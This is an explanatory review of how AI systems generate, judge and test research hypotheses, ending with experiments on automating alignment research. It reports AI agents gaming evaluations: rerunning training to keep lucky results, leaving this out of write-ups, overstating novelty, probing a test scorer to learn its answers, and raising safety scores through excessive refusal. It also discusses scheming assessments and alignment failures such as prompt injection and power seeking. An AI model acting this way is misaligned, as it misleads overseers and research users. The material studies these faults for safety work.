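The judges and experts clearly leaned in opposite directions, but the experts did not agree closely on individual cases. They gave the same verdict 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 49 per cent expected by chance given their overall preferences. The design also favours GPT-5.5 in the judges' columns. If a judge's scores contain random error, the highest of five scores will often beat a single score even when the questions are equally good. The papers' questions set a high standard because they came from well-cited published work.

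The judges preferred GPT-5.5's questions more strongly when they saw them side by side with the paper's. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's question as less obvious in 27 per cent of all cases when they scored each question alone, and in 49 per cent when they saw the two together.

Gemini had favored the generated questions, but it detected their main weakness when the instructions named it. The experts had complained that many of these questions were small variations on a background paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini score exactly this, from 0 for a broad question to 3 for one closely tied to its source. GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35, and the papers' questions averaged 0.47.

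### How a change of prompt changes the verdict

A judge with a constant bias would still be useful, because a user could correct for it. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested whether the verdicts are stable enough to allow this. They took ideas from ICLR 2026 submissions and had Claude Opus 4.6 find passages where reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. An idea counted as novel if its paper was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its area, most reviewers praised its originality, and none disputed it. The less novel ideas came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth whose originality most reviewers disputed and none praised. Leaving out everything in between made the task much easier than judging an ordinary selection of ideas.

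The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate ideas from only the name of a research area, and assumed that these were less novel than the best human ideas. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of human and AI ideas without knowing which was which. The professor chose the human idea in every pair, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong.

Sternlicht and colleagues used six models from OpenAI and Anthropic as judges. They gave each a standard prompt and then changed one thing at a time. The table shows the results for two of the judges on human ideas scored individually. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the labels "novel" and "not novel".

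| Set-up | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 80.5 | 66.6 |
| Without the warning against trivial novelty | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Without any definition of novelty | 81.2 | 61.4 |
| With five related abstracts | 80.2 | 72.6 |
| With less reasoning | 73.9 | 72.6 |

Removing the warning made Claude Opus 4.6 worse and GPT-5.4 better, so a prompt that works for one judge may be wrong for another.

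The largest change occurred when GPT-5.4 compared human ideas with generated ones. One prompt said that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts on 55.8 per cent of the same pairs, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50 per cent, when the prompt didn't mention reviewers. The prompts ask slightly different questions, since predicting reviewers' opinions differs from judging novelty directly, but a developer could reasonably use either. The instability also does not depend on the labels, because contradictory verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

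On human ideas alone, the same change of prompt moved GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. A developer who tested both judges on human papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the more stable one, even though it was the less stable judge of generated ideas.

Claims that a new system has better ideas than an older one often rest on an LLM judge, whose verdicts can depend on the prompt. Sternlicht and colleagues had LLM judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. A developer who tries several prompts and reports only the most favorable result can therefore show an apparent improvement without changing the ideas.

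More reasoning did not reliably help. Reducing it lowered scores by at most 7 points, usually made no clear difference and sometimes improved the results. Giving judges related papers helped some of them, but never by more than 16 points. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which a judge was right without the papers and wrong with them. In one, the judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but changed its answer after reading one paper on each concept. In another, it had recognised an idea as a loose combination of known parts, but then called it novel because none of the five papers contained the whole combination.

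A stronger search did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, with maximum reasoning and unlimited web searches, scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 given five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Two purpose-built novelty checkers, including the one from a later version of the AI Scientist, scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest simple prompt.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gupta and Pruthi, whose models caught 89 per cent of copies when they had the source paper, but the tasks differ. Checking a proposal against a particular paper mostly requires comparing two texts, while judging novelty also requires knowing what other work exists and how different an idea must be to count as new. A few related abstracts don't provide enough information for either judgement. It is therefore better to ask a model to compare an idea with specific papers than to ask it whether the idea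 is new.

### Agreement between human reviewers

Human experts are an imperfect standard too. Bao and colleagues analysed 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that two independent reviewers preferred the same one of two papers 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

Bao and colleagues also used the scientists' ratings to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. On new pairs, the biology version was right about novelty 69 per cent of the time and the social science version 64 per cent. General LLM judges that compared the pairs directly were right 53 to 61 per cent of the time, and their choices changed when the question was reworded.

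Exceeding 61 per cent does not make the trained model a better judge than a scientist. The reviewers compared whole papers, while the model compared hypotheses about the same paper. A judge could also score higher than 61 per cent. Suppose each reviewer independently matches the consensus of the field 73 per cent of the time. Two reviewers will agree about 61 per cent of the time (0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61), but a judge that always gave the consensus would agree with each of them 73 per cent of the time.

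Bao and colleagues' model learned to predict what scientists find novel, not whether an earlier paper contains the same idea. It would probably have repeated the reviewers' mistake about the "resonance graph". It would also need retraining as a field's knowledge and tastes change. It is best used to choose which ideas a person should look at first.

### Checking a hypothesis before testing it

A thorough check takes too long for every generated idea. Even at ten minutes each, the 230 ideas that passed in the worked example would take an expert 38 hours. It is more efficient to choose the few hypotheses that seem worth testing on other grounds and then check those carefully:

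1. State in one sentence what is supposed to be new, such as the question, the mechanism, the method or the setting. Replace any invented names with standard terms, because a search for "resonance graph" will not find a paper about adjacency matrices.
2. Search for each part separately and then for the combination. Try older terms and those of neighbouring fields, and follow the references and later citations of the closest papers. Include trial registries, theses and, in mathematics, competition problems.
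3. Search for failures as well. If someone has tested the hypothesis and found no effect, it is not new, although a larger study may still be worthwhile.
4. Compare the hypothesis with each of the closest papers, part by part. A model can help if it has the full paper and must quote the passage that contains each part. A person should read the passages.
5. Ask a specialist to assume that the idea is old and to look for the source. If one paper comes very close, ask its authors, who may also know of unpublished attempts.
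6. Record the details of the search, as in a good summary, and write "no earlier version found" instead of "novel".

If an LLM judge has to sort a large set first, the user should test it on ideas from the same generator that an expert has already identified as new or old. The test should include enough old ideas to estimate how often the judge labels them new. It also helps to run the judge with several reasonable prompts and, when it compares pairs, in both orders. If the verdicts differ, a person should decide. Agreement between prompts is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a judge that labels almost every idea new will give nearly the same verdicts under each prompt.

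## Testing hypotheses and reporting the results

An experiment can correct a mistake from any earlier step, because its outcome does not depend on what anyone has published. Suppose one system gives the tarvidol hypothesis a 5 per cent chance of being true, and another, misled by a one-sided summary, gives it 30 per cent. Researchers then run two independent trials, each with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false positive rate. If both trials give null results, the second system's estimate should fall from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent. If both are positive, the first system's estimate should rise from 5 per cent to 93 per cent.

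A weak trial changes the estimate much less. If the trial had 25 per cent power, a null result would lower the 30 per cent estimate only to 25 per cent, because the trial would probably have missed a real benefit too. Selective reporting also removes most of a test's value. If an agent analyses health records in 20 independent ways, a useless drug has a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reporting only that result should raise a 5 per cent estimate to no more than 8 per cent. Even a good test can't correct anyone else's estimate if nobody publishes the result, as happened with the 17 laboratories that found no effect of tarvidol in mice.

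### Ratings before and after the experiment

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well ratings of research ideas hold up after researchers carry out the ideas. The ideas came from the same team's earlier study, in which reviewers rated a language model's ideas higher than those of experts in language processing. In the new study, 43 researchers carried out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the experts'. Each researcher chose preferred topics but received an idea at random, without knowing its source. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, scored the results from 1 to 10.

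| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's ideas also ended up below the human ideas on all four, but those differences were not significant when each idea counted once. The study therefore shows that the model's lead disappeared, but it doesn't settle whether its ideas were worse.

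Careless work on the model's ideas does not seem to explain the drop. Reviewers rated both groups' code equally good and their projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, although the people working on the model's ideas spent fewer hours (94 on average, against 113). *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the study's reasoning, attributes the drop to the ideas and to how people judge them, since reviewers often speculate about a proposal's results but can see those of a finished project. The way the system chose its ideas may also have contributed, because it generated 4,000 candidates per topic and ranked them through a tournament, which would favour ideas that look better than they are.

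Scores before the experiment were mostly poor predictors of scores afterwards. Among the model's ideas, those rated most exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting once carried out, though 24 ideas are too few to support a firm conclusion. The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the drop in scores may be smaller for current models.

### Forecasting which idea will work

Few laboratories can spend 100 hours on every idea, so a reliable forecast of which ideas will succeed would be useful. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public machine learning leaderboards. Each model read the research goal and a description of both methods, without their results, and predicted which had scored higher. GPT-5 was right 61 per cent of the time. A much smaller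 model they trained on such pairs was right 77 per cent of the time, and a version that also explained its reasoning was right 71 per cent of the time.

Both methods in each pair had worked well enough to appear on a leaderboard. The training data leaves out ideas that failed and went unreported, so a high score does not show that the model can recognise when neither idea will work, which someone choosing among untested hypotheses also needs to know.

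When experiments run entirely on a computer, a system can try many ideas instead of forecasting their results. Si, Yang and colleagues built software that implements a model's ideas for training language models and runs the experiments in parallel (*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 2026). *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same work, reports that the software could run over 90 per cent of the ideas from two Claude models in one of its two settings.

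The model had more difficulty learning from the results. Searches that built new ideas on the best earlier ones tended to stop improving early. Rewarding the model for successful experiments improved its average idea but not its best one, because the model settled on simple ideas. Testing hypotheses by experiment can therefore make them less varied as well as correct them.

### Drug combinations from GPT-4

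Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that together would harm a line of breast cancer cells but spare ordinary breast cells. All 12 pairs it proposed were made up of drugs for other conditions, such as alcoholism, malaria and high cholesterol. Laboratory tests gave each pair a synergy score, which is positive if the two drugs do more together than the stronger one does alone.

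Five of the 12 pairs scored above zero, and three scored above both positive controls, which were pairs of established cancer drugs.

| Pair | Score in the first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole + atenolol | 4.83 | Not retested |
| Simvastatin + disulfiram | 3.29 | Positive again |
| Dipyridamole + mebendazole | 2.49 | Positive again |
| Doxorubicin + cyclophosphamide (control) | 1.02 | Not retested |
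| Furosemide + mebendazole | 0.72 | Not retested |
| Disulfiram + hydroxychloroquine | 0.60 | Positive again |

Given a summary of these results, GPT-4 proposed four more pairs, three of which had positive scores. The laboratory retested some pairs, but not the one with the highest score in the first round.

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues found none of the original pairs in the cancer literature, but other researchers had already tested several of the drugs individually on these cells. Disulfiram, which was highly toxic to the cells by itself, appeared in four of the first 12 pairs and three of the next four. GPT-4 was therefore partly recombining drugs with known or newly observed effects, which is a reasonable way to search but less surprising than finding new ones.

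A positive result also does not confirm the explanation that came with the hypothesis. GPT-4 suggested that furosemide would help by reducing sodium reabsorption, which it does in the kidneys. The drug pair still scored above zero when the laboratory tested it on breast cells in a dish.

Three successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 5 to 57 per cent. The laboratory would also have to test randomly chosen pairs of similar drugs to find out whether GPT-4 did better than chance. The only negative controls were two pairs that GPT-4 had picked as unlikely to harm the cancer cells. One of those pairs contained allopurinol, which GPT-4 had also proposed as half of a promising pair.

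The evidence on newer systems has a similar weakness. Si and colleagues point out that the 2025 papers on Co-Scientist and Robin verified only one or two of the systems' ideas by experiment. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate of 3 per cent. Reports like these would be much more informative if they stated how many hypotheses the system generated, how people chose which to test, and how many of those failed.

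### Two open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper on a scale from 1 to 6. The grades were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

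The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. The trouble began when the first experiments disappointed. Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes of failure:

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and treated the failures as findings.
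2. They did not respond creatively to criticism. Across 15 rounds of revision, their own automated reviewer never accepted a draft, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
3. They did not abandon approaches that were failing. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither started afresh afterwards.
4. They managed time and money badly. Both left more than half of the model budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline.
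5. They lost track of instructions, such as limits on length and rules about exploring. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

The agent working on tabular data tried a few detectors, found that they did not work, and argued that no detector of that kind could. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Models rarely propose that an effect is absent, but this agent concluded too quickly that one was.

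Two papers are a small sample. The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI system had written the work. The task also required a paper, so an agent could not just report that it had made no progress. In a run on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in most of the same ways. The team did not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

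### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that measured success numerically. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. The test compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

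On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and at equal training time the part that followed the task's rules achieved 15 per cent, which seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by rerunning nearly identical training and keeping the runs that scored higher by chance. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average, even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its reruns. In their write-ups, both models also overstated how novel their methods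 were.

Averaging many runs removes most of this noise. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. The post scored each solution by its average over 200 runs, which is about 14 times less noisy than a single run. The model Fable introduced new ideas, while two earlier models mostly adjusted existing settings. Models can therefore make progress on a narrow, well-measured goal.

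Epoch AI also tested models that already knew the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method, without naming it in the write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several poor results. Neither model matched the human result, and Fable 5 didn't match it even when it had the original paper. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out the idea even when they didn't have to invent it. The test covers only one invention, and other methods may be easier to find.

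Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by their agents to hide or misrepresent experiments, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the data contradicted them. The difference from Epoch AI's agents may come from the task, since Epoch AI's agents had to raise a noisy score and Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to persuade a reader. But the models and instructions also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

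### Why mathematics is different

An agent that searches 10,000 analyses of health records for a statistically significant result will find hundreds by chance. By contrast, a formal mathematical proof that passes a proof checker after 10,000 failed attempts is as sound as one that passes on the first, because the checker verifies every step and almost never accepts a false proof.

This helps explain why AI systems settled major open problems in mathematics, such as the unit distance conjecture, while agents were failing at open-ended machine learning research. What counts as a solution to a mathematical problem is known in advance, and each failed attempt uses only computing time. A checker still can't verify whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask.

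Many tasks in machine learning also have automatic graders, but these make more mistakes than a proof checker. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. The software around a benchmark can also contain errors. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a test of airline customer service in which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that did not trigger grading, and the system recorded them as failures. When Liu graded these conversations under the benchmark's own rule, the overall gap closed. An agent that used the original scores to test the hypothesis that specialised agents do better would have found false support for it.

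### What LLM reviewers reward

Once an agent has written up its results, another model may review the paper. Nguyen and Bagci (*PaperAnchor*, 2026) tested whether such reviews protect against wrong numbers. They changed five numbers in each of 60 machine learning papers to contradict the rest of the paper, then had three Claude models review the papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the models, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper.

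Removing the experiments section and every table lowered the score by about 6 points with the largest model and 2.5 with the middle one, and did not lower it with the smallest. An agent that revises its paper until the score stops rising therefore gains little by correcting its numbers.

Models can find errors when that is their only task. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best checker found 99 per cent of the errors in economics papers that contained one error each, up from about 30 per cent for the best models 18 months earlier. Checkers missed more when a paper contained several errors, and their stated confidence was too poorly calibrated to use for deciding which papers a person should check. A list of specific errors is far more useful than an overall score.

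Reviewers' scores also depend on who wrote the paper. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had models write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR. To save money, they had the writing system predict its experimental results instead of running the experiments, and they capped the size of the improvement it could claim.

| Reviewer | Human papers accepted | Model-written papers accepted |
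|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 71% |

All three reviewers preferred papers whose results nobody had observed. The average advantage was only 0.14 to 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, but enough papers were close to the threshold for it to change many decisions. Li and colleagues then showed people the 15 pairs in which the models had most strongly favoured the model-written paper. People preferred the human-written paper in 57 per cent of judgements and the model-written one in 33 per cent.

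The reviewers also gave lower scores to papers about limitations, such as studies of bias or of how models fail. Li and colleagues matched each of these with a paper that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. The papers on limitations scored 0.31 to 0.48 points lower.

Cautious wording may be a further disadvantage. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 ICLR papers in more confident and more cautious styles while keeping their scientific content. LLM reviewers consistently favoured the confident versions. But the cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, so the reviewers may have been reacting partly to unusually heavy hedging.

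LLM reviewers might well undervalue careful null results, because these often expose a limitation and need cautious wording. None of these experiments directly compared null results with positive ones. A better test would give reviewers two versions of the same study with equally precise estimates, one finding an effect and the other ruling it out.

### How papers could feed the next model

Papers that agents publish online can enter the next model's training data as well as its search results. Suppose five agents each publish a paper based on the same positive mouse study of tarvidol. The next model then encounters five papers favouring the drug. If the hypothesis starts with a probability of 10 per cent and one positive study justifies doubling the odds, the correct estimate is about 18 per cent, because all five papers rest on one experiment. A model that counts them as independent evidence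 reaches 78 per cent.

Researchers have measured several parts of this process separately. Fabricated references have become more common in published papers and have entered citation indexes. Epoch AI's agents produced misleading write-ups. In a simulation, LLM reviewers favoured model-written papers.

It is still a conjecture that such papers make the next model's hypotheses worse. The effect would depend on how many of them enter the training data, whether developers filter them out, and how much weight they have relative to older papers. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Both agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues reported mainly negative results, so agents could add null results to the literature. If those results came from weak tests, the next model might wrongly dismiss good hypotheses.

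Researchers could settle part of the question by training two copies of a small model on the same older papers, then training one further on papers written by humans and the other on papers written by AI agents on the same topics. They would then compare the two copies' forecasts for experiments that had not yet finished.

### Fixing the plan and keeping every result

The best protection against selective reporting is to decide on the analysis before seeing the results. For a study of tarvidol in health records, the agent would specify the patients, the outcome, the comparison group, the main analysis, the smallest benefit that would matter and the result that would count against the hypothesis. It can still explore other analyses, but it should label them as exploratory and test anything promising on records it has not used. In machine learning, the equivalent is to choose a method first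 and then rerun it with new random seeds. On average, a useless method would then lose the 1.5 points it gained from picking the best of ten runs.

Software outside the agent's control should log every run, including crashed and abandoned ones, with its settings, data and result. The paper can then state, for example, that the agent tried 20 analyses and one was significant. Nguyen and Bagci cite work showing that problems in AI-written research are much easier to detect from the logs and the paper together than from the paper alone. For benchmark results, Liu also recommends reporting what share of the attempts the system graded and using a single fixed version of the grading software.

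Checks work best when they run automatically. Nguyen and Bagci's software requires a writing agent to supply a few lines of code that compute each number from the raw data, and reruns the code whenever the agent edits the number. They tested it on 24 papers with up to six planted errors each. When the agent could choose whether to use the check, an average of 2.96 errors per paper remained, about the same as the 3.08 without it. When the check ran after every edit, no errors remained, even when the agent had instructions to keep its results favourable. The check doesn't verify that the code computes what the sentence describes. In one case, an agent wrote that there were 14 series of data, although two were variants of others, and its code also returned 14.

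Finally, failed tests should be reported where people and systems searching for them can find them. Few researchers will write a full paper about each one, but an agent can produce a short public record from its log. For each hypothesis, the record should give the planned test, the estimate with its margin of error, and whether the failure was due to the hypothesis or to a fault such as a crashed program. It should use the standard name of the drug or method so that later searches find it, and link to any earlier report based on the same data so that one experiment is not counted twice.

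## Experiments in automating alignment research

Much alignment research is ordinary machine learning, in which someone trains a model in a new way and tests whether it behaves better. Agents can already run such experiments by themselves. It is much less clear whether they can do the parts of alignment research that have no score to improve.

### Three alignment tasks

One common task is to reduce a fault that researchers can already measure, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. A researcher might ask a model 500 factual questions, object to each correct answer, and count how often the model abandons its answer. The researcher then trains the model differently and repeats the test.

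Someone also has to design the evaluation. Counting results can't settle whether an evaluation measures the right thing, so the designer has to read examples and think about how a model could do well for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that never changes its answer would pass the sycophancy test, even if it also ignored users who were right.

The hardest task is to judge whether all the evidence shows a new system to be safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the result an overall safety assessment. Their version estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment relies on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, because nobody can check the estimate by putting the system where it could do serious harm and seeing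 what happens.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score improved. In empirical work, they interpret experiments and test the interpretation with further experiments. In conceptual work, they can only think and argue. Reducing sycophancy on a fixed test is number-go-up work. Designing an evaluation is mostly empirical, since a researcher can try the evaluation on models. An overall safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to decide how far the test results apply to untested situations.

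### Proposals to automate the work

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and running it on vast amounts of computing power. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the project, argued that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured and gave it four years.

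The team planned first to find a way to train models on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, partly by having other AI systems help with the evaluation. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. Finally, it would train misaligned models on purpose and check that its methods caught them. The announcement did not specify which parts of the research people would still do.

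Carlsmith's main argument for automating alignment research is that human researchers will probably run out of time if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety work still depends on a small number of people. Carlsmith's goal is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which Leike had earlier called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Building it should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and it could then help build one.

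In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes automating empirical work first, because experiments expose many mistakes, and then using the automated researchers to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, they could test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use AI to reproduce recent string theory results that the AI has never seen. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual progress. The commenter had looked up how quickly the body reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters and found very different published figures. If the objection is right, empirical alignment research may be harder to automate than Carlsmith expects.

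In Carlsmith's plan, people can still supervise the research and step in when they see a problem. Others want to prepare for a full hand-off, after which human oversight would make little difference to safety. They would first require the AI systems to be more capable than the researchers they replace and at least as trustworthy. A hand-off could also happen without anyone choosing it, if agents produce more research than people can check.

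Bowkis and colleagues describe how the division of work between agents and people might change. Early on, agents improve scores, generate test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the targets and write the overall safety assessment. Later, agents also invent the measures and increasingly write the assessment, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. The experiments so far belong to the early stage.

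### A weak model teaching a stronger one

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak model labels training examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for future models much smarter than people, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* explains.

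The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels, the PGR is 0.5.

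Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents chose their own experiments and shared findings and code through a forum. One of their simpler methods scored 0.68. It trained the strong model first on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, then on all of them.

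The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they could select methods that happened to suit those questions. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. An agent could change its answer to a single test question, submit again, and learn the correct answer from whether the score rose or fell. On maths problems, one shortcut was to pick the most common answer, which was often correct. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels or the strong model's abilities. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Some of the shortcuts also worked on the harder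 test questions meant to expose them.

Wen and colleagues tested whether two methods that the agents had developed on chatbot answers transferred to maths and code. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on maths. They ran their only production-scale test on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a method that had previously scored 0.78. The method improved the result by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's preferences poorly, so a better implementation might work.

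### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on a broader set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). The agents tried to reduce ten faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, the researchers withheld one test from the agents.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Content of the hidden test |
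|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | Conversations in which the user keeps pushing back |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | Unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in data it processes | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | New text-based games |
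| Deception | Contradicts its own belief under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under European data protection law |
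| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the user's goal | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

In each run, four agents first wrote a shared survey of the literature. Five other agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a short paper. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Separate software scored the result and posted it where the other agents could see it. The rules banned training on test data or on text generated by the agent or any larger model.

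The agents had to finish each paper before seeing any results, and the system then locked the paper, as in preregistration. The system also kept all 1,601 proposed methods, including those that failed, so this small literature avoided the file-drawer problem, in which negative results go unpublished.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests. For each test, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that does poorly on one test. If a method closes 50, 50 and 2 per cent of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 34 per cent but the geometric mean is 17 per cent. If any test shows no improvement, the overall score is zero.

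The agents improved the score for all ten faults. Their best methods closed 82 per cent of the gap for deception and 26 per cent for sycophancy. The best method for each fault also beat the original model on the hidden test.

Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios, talks with the target model and rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The agents' methods reduced bad behaviour for almost every fault, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The Petri results are better evidence than the scores the agents were trying to raise, because Chen and colleagues did not use the Petri results to choose the methods.

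Using several tests was important. When a team worked on prompt injection with a single test, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test, but it closed only 2 per cent of the gap on a second prompt injection test and made the result on a third worse. Further gains in the score may also bring little real improvement. For deception, the original model's Petri rating was 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced it to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two faults, so this pattern is tentative.

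The methods may also have damaged other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced performance in general knowledge, maths or following instructions, but their tests could miss drops as large as about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by at least 9.5 points for five of them.

### Larger models and a version of Claude

Reducing one fault can worsen another, so Chen and colleagues also had agents work on a slightly different list of ten faults all at once. Twelve agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another twelve on one with 72 billion. The average Petri rating across the faults fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one.

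The main obstacle was that a model can appear safer by refusing more requests. The researchers had included a check in advance for methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed scored 21.6. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed the check, as did every method that scored between them. Without the check, the agents' apparent success would have been more than twice as large, and the resulting model would have been less useful.

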